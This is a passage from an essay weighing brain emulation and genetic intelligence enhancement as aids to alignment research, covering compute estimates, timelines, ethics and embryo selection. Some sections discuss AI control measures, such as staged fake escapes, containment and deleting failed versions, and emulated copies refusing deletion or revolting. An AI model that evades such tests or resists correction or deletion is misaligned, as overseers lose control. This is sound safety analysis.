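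Emulations would also be scarce, because each would need 20,000 chips. djbinder uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s for AI by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. One per cent of these could run 20 emulations in 2026 and 50 in 2027. The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

### The case for a speed limit of about five

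Each step of an emulation represents 100 microseconds of the brain's time, so if the emulation runs *N* times as fast as a person, the computer has 100/*N* microseconds to finish each step. All the chips have to finish one step before any of them starts the next.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes 345 operations per step, and an H100 working with less precise numbers can do about 130 trillion operations per second. The time to compute one step is therefore

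(4.3 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 345) / (1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 11 microseconds.

At five times human speed, the computer has 20 microseconds per step. The neuron calculations take about 11 of these, which leaves about 9 for the synapses and for sending spikes between chips. At ten times human speed, the computer has only 10 microseconds per step, so it can't finish the neuron calculations. djbinder concludes that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed.

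Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes that the chips always work at their maximum rate. At half that rate, a step would take 23 microseconds, and the emulation could not quite reach 4.5 times human speed. In the largest simulation so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips in 2024, at 1/120 of real time. According to Schons, they simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which takes ten hours at that speed. They included only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and estimated the wiring from an MRI scan. Most of the delay came from chips waiting for messages from other chips. Running an emulation at five times human speed would require a program 600 times as fast as theirs, with a more complicated model.

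The limit of five times human speed comes from the size of the cluster, so a project with enough money could exceed it by adding chips. With 80,000 chips, each would have a quarter as many neurons and could compute a step in about three microseconds. That might allow 20 times human speed, which gives the computer five microseconds per step. The cluster would cost $160,000 an hour, but an hour of the emulation's thinking would cost $8,000, the same as at five times human speed. djbinder sees a firmer barrier beyond 100 times human speed, where a step would last less than one microsecond. A message takes about that long to cross the network and return, so adding chips would no longer help.

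### Why others expect a thousandfold speed-up

For the calculation, Salamon assumed emulations a thousand times faster than people, and Robin Hanson has also expected them to run thousands of times faster. If they were only five times faster, Salamon's four-year lead would yield 20 years of thinking instead of 4,000. That would still be useful, since thinking five times as fast nearly halved the length of the hypothetical ten-year project, but it would not give researchers centuries to rebuild the field's concepts.

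The higher estimates start by comparing neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times per second, with transistors, which can switch billions of times. An emulation could exploit this difference if every neuron had its own circuit, but in djbinder's design millions of neurons share each chip.

Engineers have built neuromorphic computers, whose circuits work more like neurons than ordinary computer circuits do. Hala Point, a system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, about 75 such machines could hold a human brain's neurons, but its synapses would need more than 1,300. These computers reduce computation by working only when a spike arrives, which suits simple neurons better than detailed ones whose voltages change continuously.

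djbinder's 100-fold barrier also assumes that all the chips have to synchronise every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. In a real brain, signals between distant regions take several milliseconds to arrive. Chips that simulate distant regions could therefore exchange messages less often, if the designers kept closely connected neurons together. This would relax the limit, though nobody knows by how much, because neurons have many connections and any division of the brain cuts through some of them.

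Faster processors will not automatically solve the communication problem, because the links between chips are improving more slowly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has tripled every two years over the past two decades, while the capacity of those links has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. If both trends continued, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 years for processing and 41 for the links. Thousandfold speeds therefore seem more plausible after decades of building computers for emulations than in the first few years after a successful scan.

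The other disagreement is about how much detail an emulation needs. The memo cites Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second may be enough to match what the brain does. djbinder's central case uses about 600 times as many, even after all the savings. If a simpler model of the neuron also worked with steps of one millisecond, the computer would have ten times as long for each step. That change alone would raise the limit from five to 50.

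Developers might also train a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation they had already built. djbinder guesses that this could work for a few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months. The smaller network might only simulate the person, rather than emulate them.

### Why AGI would not deliver emulations at once

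If AGI arrives first, it could help to build emulations. Software could trace neurons almost for free and design better experiments. But Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole project as much as it speeds up the parts, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue. djbinder estimates how long the slow steps would take even with superintelligent help:

| Step | Months | What takes the time |
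|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and learn | 3–12 | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 | Researchers have to scan a mouse, run the emulation, compare its behaviour and fix mistakes |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 | Chemical preparation takes weeks, and imaging follows |

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they take seven to 20 months. djbinder considers about six months very optimistic and more than a year realistic. The memo's summary suggests several years, which could be right if tests fail or a cautious project also tries the method on monkeys.

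The range for the first step is wide because so little is known about how the brain learns. Researchers would stimulate neurons, preserve them at chosen moments and examine their molecules. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many the project would need. If AI could simulate the molecules with sufficient accuracy, two batches of neurons might be enough, one to derive the learning rules and another to check them.

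Emulating a human without first emulating a mouse would be reckless. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the scan misses a protein that turns out to matter, researchers can't go back for it. Learning is especially slow to test. A fast emulation of a mouse could live through a year in a few months, but researchers would still have to wait the full year for the real mice they compare it with.

djbinder doubts that a superintelligence would find a quicker method, but admits to not having looked very hard. A scan has to extract petabytes of data at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. The best optical methods for living brains resolve about one micrometre, some 70 times coarser, and reach only a millimetre deep.

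For alignment, this delay matters most if companies keep developing AI, because AGI systems might become dangerous well within a year. Suppose instead that governments pause AI development for three years when AGI arrives, and that the first emulations follow after 18 months. If the emulations run at five times human speed, a continuous line of thought could receive 1.5 + 5 × 1.5 = 9 years of work by the end of the pause. If the pause lasted only 18 months, emulations would add no research time before it ended.

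Could spending more money now shorten the delay? djbinder thinks not by much. The hardest step is working out how neurons learn, and an AGI could soon redo most of whatever people achieve on it beforehand. On djbinder's guesses, $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. That would matter only if a pause collapsed in exactly the time saved. If a pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month and emulation takes *T* months, the probability of a collapse in a short period Δ around month *T* is about

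*h*Δe<sup>−*hT*</sup>.

This is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*). With Δ = 0.3 and *T* = 12, the money adds at most 0.9 percentage points to the chance of having emulations before the pause ends.

The formula is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.3 months, which is based on a guess about how much early work an AGI would make obsolete. If ten years of work on mice and plasticity saved six months, and the same $100 million accounted for 15 per cent of that saving, the gain would be 0.9 months and the maximum benefit would triple. Early experiments might also show that some part of the plan cannot work, which would be useful to know before a government bases a pause on it.

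## Would an emulated researcher be safer than an AI?

Running an emulated researcher at $40,000 an hour makes sense only for work that people would not trust to a much cheaper AI system. The host of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents trust as the key difference between uploading and OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research. Both plans would produce fast researchers, but an upload might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model because it began as a human.

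### The case for trusting an emulation

If an emulation had the values and weaknesses of someone its colleagues had known for decades, they could predict its behaviour much better than an AI's. People know from long experience how vanity, fear and exhaustion affect judgement, and they have built institutions to catch fraud and favouritism. They have only a few years' experience with advanced AI systems, which can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

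A project could also choose whom to scan. It could interview candidates for months, look at how they had used any power they held, and record their answers to hundreds of questions. After the scan, friends and colleagues could ask the emulation the same questions and judge whether they were talking to the same person.

This argument applies only to an emulation of a particular person. The generic emulations that Schons expects first would combine data from many brains, so nobody would have known the person beforehand. Scanning destroys the brain, so testers could compare even an emulation of a particular person only with records and other people's memories. Interviews also reveal little about how candidates would behave with more power than they have ever had, and anyone who wanted the role would have a reason to make a good impression.

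### What small errors might do to a person

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder suggests that the brain's moment-to-moment signalling is robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, but that its learning rules are more fragile. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and lack of sleep disrupts memory storage. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore drift in ways that resemble the effects of years on a drug. djbinder thinks it quite possible that uploading would produce somebody "effectively drunk or insane".

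These examples don't show that every small error would ruin a person's character, since millions of people take antidepressants without becoming untrustworthy. But a drug acts on a limited number of targets in an otherwise normal brain, whereas an emulation could contain thousands of different errors at once.

The kind of error matters too. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggested that random noise in the neurons' spikes might average out. The post's author instead expects whole processes to be missing or distorted. For instance, an emulation might not dread things it should. It could then seem normal in a long conversation about mathematics and still make terrible decisions about risk.

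Gradual changes take a long time to detect. Testers would need two calendar years to watch an emulation running at five times human speed live through ten years. Frequent resets would prevent these changes, but very short-lived copies may have poor judgement. The same commenter thought that emulated people could at least grade one another's work reliably. The post's author replied that people who exist for only 30 seconds could not tell good work from bad, so they would either let serious mistakes through or reject almost everything. The author guessed that five to ten hours might be enough and that a month probably would be. Even ten hours of useful work would require the emulation to form memories, which would take a working model of plasticity.

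### A perfect copy in unfamiliar conditions

Even a perfect copy would live in conditions that no human has experienced. It would have no biological body, and it would know that its operators could pause, copy or delete it. At Salamon's thousandfold speed-up, emulated researchers would experience thousands of years, and nobody knows what happens to a person's values over such a long life. At five times human speed, they would experience a four-year project as 20 years, which fits within an ordinary lifetime. They could also slow down to spend an hour with their families, losing five hours of work. Slower emulations would therefore behave more predictably, though they would do less research.

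Self-modification would take emulated people further from anything humans have experienced. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats self-modification as the main reason to want an emulation, since an emulated person might raise their own intelligence and use it to prevent a catastrophe. The post also warns that they might accidentally damage their values or that power might corrupt them, but judges the risk probably worth taking if the alternative is unaligned AI. djbinder is more sceptical, arguing that small chemical changes already alter personality and that making someone much smarter is a far larger change. djbinder adds that the effects may be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose developers designed its architecture. A project that only needed faster researchers could forbid self-modification.

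History also gives little reason to trust ordinary people with extreme power. Another commenter on the post expected greatly enhanced emulations to create a very unequal society, and pointed out that powerful groups have rarely treated weaker ones well. Choosing candidates carefully might help, but any small group would be unrepresentative. Selecting for skill in philosophy, for example, would probably produce a group with a much higher share of atheists than the general population, and many people would object to handing that group humanity's future.

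A researcher doesn't need to hold power, however. The project could keep its emulations on isolated computers, scan several people who disagree with one another, and ask outsiders to check the results. These precautions would work well if the emulations produced a proof that ordinary mathematicians could follow, but badly if they designed a superintelligence using ideas that nobody else understood, because people would have to trust the emulations' judgment that it was safe.

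### Is an AI system easier to inspect?

djbinder doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system even if the copy were accurate. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a human head, and by the time emulations exist they will have spent far more effort on designing, aligning and testing AI systems.

The first part of this claim compares AI systems with biological people. An emulation is also a computer program, so its operators could record the state of every simulated neuron. They could stop it, change one thing and run it again from the same moment. But they would not understand the recordings, and AI developers have the same problem. A commenter on the net-harmful post, arguing about something else, noted that developers already know every activation in their AI models and still don't understand the algorithms inside them. Dario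 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", though he also wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

Brains may even be easier to interpret in some respects. By the 1960s, experimenters with crude electrodes had found places in the brain where stimulation acts as a reward. But a signal that makes an animal press a lever is not the same as what the animal values, and a safety check that confused the two could fail badly.

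djbinder's point about testing is stronger. Developers can run an AI model through millions of test cases cheaply and retrain it if it fails. A thousand hours of interviews with one emulation, at normal human speed, would cost $40 million in computing alone. Nobody has an emulation to practise on either. On the other hand, interviewers would understand an honest emulation's answers without any special tools, because they have the same kind of mind.

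### Would partial emulations speed up AI?

Salamon worried in 2011 that research on emulation would also speed up brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this into an argument against trying to build emulations at all:

1. Neuroscience advances gradually, so researchers will be able to emulate parts of the brain, or some of its learning rules, long before they can emulate a whole person.
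2. Some of these partial emulations will contain what makes human thinking powerful.
3. AI companies can combine them with ordinary machine learning, and don't need the result to be humanlike.
4. AI will therefore become more capable before any emulated person exists to make it safer.

The post concludes that solving nearly all of the problem would be very good, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of it would be quite bad. It considers a research programme much more likely to end up in that range. For example, a sensible project would emulate a mouse first, and somebody else could then take the model of the mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it as an AI system. The author doubts that a project this large could keep its methods secret for the many years it would need.

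One objection in the comments is that AI companies are progressing rapidly without help from neuroscience. The author answers that the plan to use emulations assumes they will be able to do something AI systems cannot. If so, that ability will exist in a computer before the first emulation is complete, and other people will be able to take it. This is a good answer to people who want emulations for their superior intelligence, but a weaker one to people who want emulations because they trust them, since a trustworthy researcher could be useful without any ability that AI companies lack.

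The author also worries that during a pause in AI development, when emulations would be most useful, research on brain algorithms could become a way around the ban.

Steven Byrnes agrees that a project aiming for complete human emulations would probably do more harm than good, but he strongly supports mapping connectomes. In his view, the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns. A connectome doesn't show that, and tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex already exist, so he expects a full map to add little. He thinks the map would reveal much more about the older parts of the brain that produce innate drives such as compassion and loneliness. These parts contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise about ten a year, so the work would take centuries at that rate. The post's author is sceptical that the maps would help much with alignment,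 and thinks publishing them would make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

In an appendix to the memo, djbinder estimates the size of the spillover from spending $100 million on emulation research. The calculation multiplies two fractions:

- Neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of progress in AI. Neural networks began as an idea from biology, but few of the field's recent advances owe anything to the brain.
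- The $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience.

The product is 0.21 per cent of a year's progress, so the money would bring AI forward by about 0.8 days, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days. djbinder also considers a sudden breakthrough. If there were a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience would make a discovery worth five years of AI progress, neuroscience's average contribution would be 10 per cent, the figure in the high estimate.

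The post and the memo disagree less than they seem to, because $100 million would not pay for anything close to a human emulation. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks on the central estimate and a year on the high one. The central estimate also relies on AI having gained little from neuroscience so far. The post accepts this, but attributes it to neuroscience not yet having got far enough to be useful. The memo is therefore good evidence that modest research is fairly harmless, but much weaker evidence about a large programme that comes close to succeeding.

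### Groups of copies that act as one

An owner who can run one emulation can run many copies of it, given enough chips. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour superorganisms, his term for groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

The advantage comes mostly from how easily owners can copy emulations. Alex Altair and Sotala explain in a reference article on the idea that a group can preserve and multiply whichever members have useful traits. For example, it could make a hundred slightly altered copies of one emulation, test them on a task, keep the best and delete the other 99. If the copies refused to be deleted, the group would have to keep running all of them, at $4 million an hour instead of $40,000. Groups whose members accept deletion would improve faster and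 more cheaply. But each round selects for usefulness and loyalty to the group, so after many rounds the survivors' values might have little in common with those of the person originally scanned.

Shulman thought superorganisms could increase the risk of somebody overriding human values, but that their internal coordination might also help solve global coordination problems. Copies that trust one another completely could keep agreements that rival governments cannot.

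Companies and governments depend on many people, some of whom refuse orders or report abuses. A workforce copied from one obedient person might contain no one who would do either, which would give its owner an unusual kind of power. If the copies were loyal to one another instead, the owner could face a strike or revolt in which every worker took part. The danger would be limited at first, because each emulation would need so many chips, but it would grow as hardware became cheaper.

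None of this makes AI systems safer by comparison. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to any intelligent software that people can copy, and compared groups of copies to social insects. Emulation projects could reduce the risk by scanning many different people and limiting the number of copies of each, though both measures would make the projects somewhat less efficient.

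### Can anyone consent to the scan?

djbinder remarks that scanning means killing the volunteer, at least temporarily. A project could wait for volunteers to die naturally, but it couldn't then plan when to scan them, and illness or old age might already have damaged their brains. Scanning a healthy researcher in the middle of a career would mean deliberately ending a life that could have continued for decades.

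Whether the scan counts as death depends on the philosophical question of whether the emulation is the same person as the volunteer. If it is, the scan resembles a very dangerous operation. If it isn't, the volunteer dies, and a new person wakes up who remembers agreeing to everything but never consented. Even if the emulation is the same person, people can usually withdraw their consent, and ten copies of one volunteer might disagree about whether to go on.

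The first volunteers would also know very little about what they were agreeing to. No one could tell them what being an emulation is like, or how likely they were to wake up confused or in distress. Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that doctors need stronger evidence of informed consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment, because the donor doesn't benefit medically. Volunteering for a destructive scan to help with AI safety would seem to call for even stronger evidence.

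### Running, pausing and deleting a person

These duties depend on whether an emulation can have experiences or interests. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* argues that an emulation would clearly matter morally, because the features of a mind that matter are computational and an emulation would share them. Some philosophers believe consciousness requires biology, and it is hard to see how an experiment could prove them wrong.

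Bradley and Saad think certainty that an emulation is conscious is unnecessary. They suggest that it would be reasonable to think an emulation is at least 50 per cent likely to be conscious and have interests, and unreasonable to put the chance that it has interests comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. Even 1 per cent is far more than the risk of serious harm that people accept from airlines or drinks companies.

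On this view, deleting the only running copy of an emulation would normally be as serious as killing a person. A project couldn't easily justify the deletion as self-defence, because the project would have created the danger. Pausing an emulation seems less serious if somebody later restarts it, but a permanent pause has the same result as deletion.

Storage cost is a weak reason to delete an emulation. At the cloud storage price djbinder uses, keeping one emulation's two petabytes would cost about $40,000 a month, the same as running it for an hour. But Bradley and Saad warn that saving backups does not resolve the problem of deletion, because somebody has to decide when to make them, and each backup may become another person whom someone eventually deletes.

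The plan to divide research among short-lived copies raises a harder question. If a copy works for an hour, reports its answer and stops, while another copy of the same person carries on, has someone died or only forgotten an hour? Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive having their memory erased, but they think deleting a whole copy destroys a person. The longer a copy runs, the more memories it has that no other copy shares, so the comparison with forgetting becomes less convincing.

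### Aligning a mind and treating it well

Bradley and Saad argue that the usual methods for making an AI system safe would be serious wrongs if the system were a person. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is barely coherent at first, so the company adjusts her by trial and error until she can think clearly. It then works to make her safe to sell, over millions of subjective years.

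| Safety measure | Purpose | Wrong done to Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Staging fake escapes and watching what she does | To learn how she behaves when she thinks she is free | Deception and surveillance |
| Editing her beliefs and goals | To remove dangerous motives | Brainwashing |
| Keeping her on secure computers | To prevent escape | Imprisoning an innocent person |
| Limiting her abilities | To stop her from seeking power | Stunting her development |
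| Deleting versions that fail | To keep unsafe versions from running | Killing |

They list ten such wrongs in all. The others are creating her for the company's ends, making her suffer, exploiting her labour and denying her any political voice.

Bradley and Saad reject the defence that the company makes up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle anyone to punch her in the nose. Emma's pleasure also does nothing for the earlier versions of her that the company deleted. If every company justified harming emulations by arguing that a less scrupulous rival would treat them even worse, the companies would together create the race that each of them feared.

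A third defence is that the company could design Emma to want this treatment, or ask for her consent. But she has no settled values at the start, so the company can get her agreement only after using the methods it needs to justify. She also can't easily give informed consent to tests that work only if she doesn't know about them.

Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until somebody solves these problems, though they don't claim that it can't be done ethically. They apply the same argument to near-future AI systems that might have moral interests, so choosing AI over emulation doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. That choice may make the problem less likely, because the case for an emulation's moral status is stronger.

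The scale of Emma's suffering doesn't fit the early emulations that djbinder describes. She goes through about ten million subjective years of one stage of testing in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, this would take roughly a million copies running on 20 billion chips, which is 200 times the number forecast for the end of 2027.

A faithful emulation of a willing researcher would also avoid some of the wrongs. The volunteer would already have values, so the company would not have to create them through training. Before the scan, the volunteer could agree to isolation, constant monitoring and surprise tests, much as people accept harsh conditions on submarines and in space. The project could pay the emulation and let it quit. But these arrangements depend on the copy being accurate enough that its operators don't need to correct its mind. If they find errors after the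 scan, they will have to choose between running a person they don't trust, shutting that person down, and editing them as the company edits Emma.

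## Could people be made smart enough in time?

Augmenting people doesn't require copying a mind, so it avoids the errors and most of the cost of emulation. But augmented people would still think at biological speed. The argument for augmentation is that the quality of thinking may matter more than its speed.

In a 2023 discussion of davidad's uploading plan, Yudkowsky said he did not think faster researchers would be enough. He guessed that researchers of today's ability, given a hundred years to work on alignment, would pick a plausible-sounding solution that didn't work, and that everyone would die when somebody relied on it. He still expected uploading to help, because people could also upgrade uploaded minds.

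Extra time might not help if reviewers accept too many bad alignment proposals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one proposal in a thousand would work, and that reviewers accept 90 per cent of the good proposals and 5 per cent of the bad ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the accepted proposals would then work. Doubling the time would double the number of proposals but leave this percentage unchanged. If better reviewers accepted only one in ten thousand of the bad proposals, about 90 per cent of the accepted ones would work.

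This is roughly the improvement that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. They point out that Einstein worked out general relativity by thinking hard about limited evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Like Carlsmith, they expect augmented people to keep ordinary human motives. These people would only need to be smart enough to design an aligned superintelligence, instead of training one and hoping it turns out aligned. They would not have to be superintelligent themselves.

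Several readers disagreed with Yudkowsky's guess. One thought that ordinary researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years if it is solvable at all. Another asked whether the guess also applied to the most careful tenth of today's researchers. A third wondered why people would have to build AGI at the end of the century if they still had doubts. If Yudkowsky can already tell that most approaches will fail, it is also unclear why a whole field could not learn to do the same in a hundred years.

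The critics can also use the invented numbers. If three reviewers judged each proposal independently, with the original error rates, and all three had to approve it, about 85 per cent of the approved proposals would work. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether researchers make independent mistakes. If they share a blind spot, a third reviewer adds little. But a century would also give them time to find proofs and run experiments, which can expose mistakes that every reviewer would make.

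Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) aims for many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level he puts at one person in a trillion. This would be an IQ of 205, at 15 points per standard deviation. Only about 117 billion people have ever lived, so probably nobody has reached it, and no test could measure it reliably. The overview compares the possible methods in a summary table but labels the figures "made-up numbers", so the mechanisms and the measurements behind them are more informative.

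### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of these genetic methods that parents can already use. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each. Software calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents choose which embryo to implant. Companies sell this screening mainly to reduce the risk of disease.

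The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is approximately

*i*<sub>*n*</sub> × *r* × *σ*.

Here *i*<sub>*n*</sub> is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The accuracy *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ among siblings, and *σ* is the standard deviation of their IQs. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so *σ* is about 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points.

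The overview cites an existing score that explains more than 12 per cent of the differences in IQ between people, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. If the score worked equally well among siblings, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 5.7 IQ points (1.54 × 0.35 × 10.6). The table also shows the gain for a weaker and a stronger score.

| Embryos | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.35 | *r* = 0.45 |
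|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 9.3 | 12.0 |

Benson-Tilsen thinks embryo selection now comes close to an average gain of half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, and can reach it in some cases. With ten embryos, a gain that large would require a correlation of about 0.46 between predicted and actual IQ among siblings.

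Geneticists have several reasons to expect smaller gains. A score that predicts differences between unrelated people may partly reflect their upbringing or ancestry. Siblings share both, so scores for intelligence and education usually predict less well within families. Most of the data also come from people of European descent, and the scores are less accurate for everyone else. Some variants associated with higher test scores are also associated with autism, so parents who select for one trait may unknowingly select for the other. The best embryo doesn't always lead to a birth, and if the parents have to use the second best of ten, the expected gain falls from 5.7 points to 3.7.

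The gain for a particular child is also hard to predict from the average. With ten embryos and a correlation of 0.35, the chosen child would have only about a 65 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen sibling.

Selecting from more embryos would not produce people far beyond Einstein, because the gain grows very slowly with the number of embryos. Even a thousand embryos would add only about 12 points if the genetic predictor had a correlation of 0.35 with IQ. Selection would matter mainly if it were widely used, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. If a random tenth of all children gained 7.5 points, about 1.6 times as many people would have IQs of 160 or more.

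### Building a genome

Germline engineering would start from a cell whose genome contains far more favourable variants than any natural embryo. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is the method that will work, and describes three ways to make such a cell:

- Researchers could use CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA, to edit stem cells again and again.
- They could make cultured cells go through meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a parent's genes into sperm or eggs. They would keep the cells with the highest scores, combine them and repeat the process. This would compress several generations of selection into a few months, without any births in between.
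- They could pick the best copies of individual chromosomes from many cells and assemble them in one.

He estimates the effect of a genome whose score is ten standard deviations above average. If the score's correlation with IQ is at least one third, the expected gain is at least 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points. He guesses that repeated meiosis could provide this much selection for very roughly $100,000 per genome, if somebody first works out how to make meiosis happen in a dish.

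The estimate assumes that a linear relationship continues far beyond the data. No one has had a genetic score ten standard deviations above average, so nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of favourable variants would still add up when combined. The estimate also uses a correlation measured across the population. If the variants' own effects justify a correlation of only 0.25, the gain falls to about 37 points. Neither this gain nor the original estimate would raise someone of average intelligence by seven standard deviations. At a correlation of one third, that would take a genetic score 21 standard deviations above the mean, although starting from the genes of exceptional parents would lower the score needed.

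Getting the right chemical marks on the DNA is probably harder than making the genome. Sperm and eggs carry marks that help control which genes the embryo switches on, and a cell grown in a dish has the wrong ones. Benson-Tilsen calls correcting them the main bottleneck. Biologists do not fully understand which marks healthy development needs or how to put them in place. Some proposals would avoid part of the problem by using chromosomes from natural sperm, eggs or embryos, which already have the correct marks.

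There is very little evidence from human births. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited at a single gene to make them resistant to HIV. Intelligence depends on thousands of genes, so changing it is a far larger task. Yudkowsky and Soares say biotechnology researchers have told them of promising near-term approaches to enhancing intelligence, but the two consider it very uncertain whether any would work.

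### Changing an adult brain

Methods that enhance adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. They could also help people who already know the field, and adults can consent to an experiment.

One option is to edit the same genetic variants into an adult's brain cells. Doctors treat some blood diseases by removing a patient's cells, editing them and putting them back, but they cannot do this with a brain. The editing tools would have to cross the blood-brain barrier and reach an enormous number of neurons while doing little damage to their DNA. Many of the relevant genes have also had their effect by adulthood. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* (2023), a post arguing that humans must merge with machines to keep control, notes that much of the variation in cognitive ability arises during early brain development. The overview puts the optimistic ceiling for adult editing at two or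 three standard deviations.

Brain–computer interfaces use electrodes to read signals from neurons and can also stimulate them. They already let some paralysed people type and move a cursor. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why making a healthy person smarter is much harder. A screen already delivers information to the brain quickly, in a form the visual system handles well. To do better, an interface would have to connect new knowledge with a person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows how the brain encodes these. The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* similarly thinks that researchers working with an AI system would be limited by how fast they think rather than how fast they communicate.

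Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons may learn to use new connections without anyone having to program them. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long insulated fibres that join distant regions, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that long-range communication is important for intelligence. Millions of electrodes in several regions, joined by wires or optical fibres, could add more long-range connections. A link between two people might be useful with perhaps a hundredth as many connections, though he doubts that it would make them much better at philosophical problems.

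Current brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect would probably need more than a million. That is at least a hundredfold increase, and each tenfold step could take several years. The electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which might be acceptable with a thousand electrodes but not with a million.

Other proposals are even less developed. Surgeons might transplant more than a hundred million laboratory-grown neurons, if the new cells would integrate with the existing ones. Drugs might reopen the periods of childhood in which people learn fastest, but the brain may have permanently lost some of the connections that made such fast learning possible. Benson-Tilsen dismisses existing nootropics, brain training and better sleep as ways to produce exceptional thinkers, even where they benefit people.

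Adult methods may not be faster overall. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen argues that developing one could take decades. (Reprogenetics is his word for the genetic methods used before birth.) Billions of living people provide data about which genetic variants go with higher intelligence, but there is no comparable record of what improves an adult brain. Researchers would have to try a treatment on a few volunteers and wait months or years to test them. Practice also raises intelligence test scores, which makes small gains from a treatment hard to detect. Animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it would help somebody do philosophy. An augmented adult might also need years to develop new ways of thinking before anyone could see the full benefit.

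This work therefore itself requires a long series of research steps that must be done in order. A very large project could test several methods at once, but it couldn't make each volunteer's brain adapt faster. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join such a project if it existed and had enough money and volunteers.

### Waiting for children to grow up

A child conceived in December 2026 would turn 20 in 2047. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) says an enhanced child would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen estimates a delay of at least 15 to 20 years. Von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about 20, so Benson-Tilsen's estimate may be reasonable for the most gifted.

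Germline engineering would take longer because somebody has to develop it first. Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make the strong version technically possible in five to ten years. He gives this estimate in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), his list of ways augmentation could make AI more dangerous. If the first children needed 15 to 20 years to grow up, they could begin research 20 to 30 years from now. Another commenter expects it to take about fifty years, because he thinks doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before they made larger changes to the next.

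If AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, a pause would have to last 10 to 20 years just for the first engineered researchers to start work. If they needed 20 years to solve alignment, the pause would have to last 30 to 40 years. A child selected as an embryo today would need a pause of about ten years to start work, and would probably be only a few IQ points ahead of their siblings. Yudkowsky said in a 2023 interview that he did not expect there to be enough time for genetically engineered humans.

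Benson-Tilsen agrees that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. He replies that nobody should be certain that it will, and supports this with a calculation. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that AGI arrives, given that it hasn't arrived already. The median wait is then less than 14 years. If augmented people would make the world safe in 50 years, and extra work now brings this forward to 40, the chance of surviving rises by

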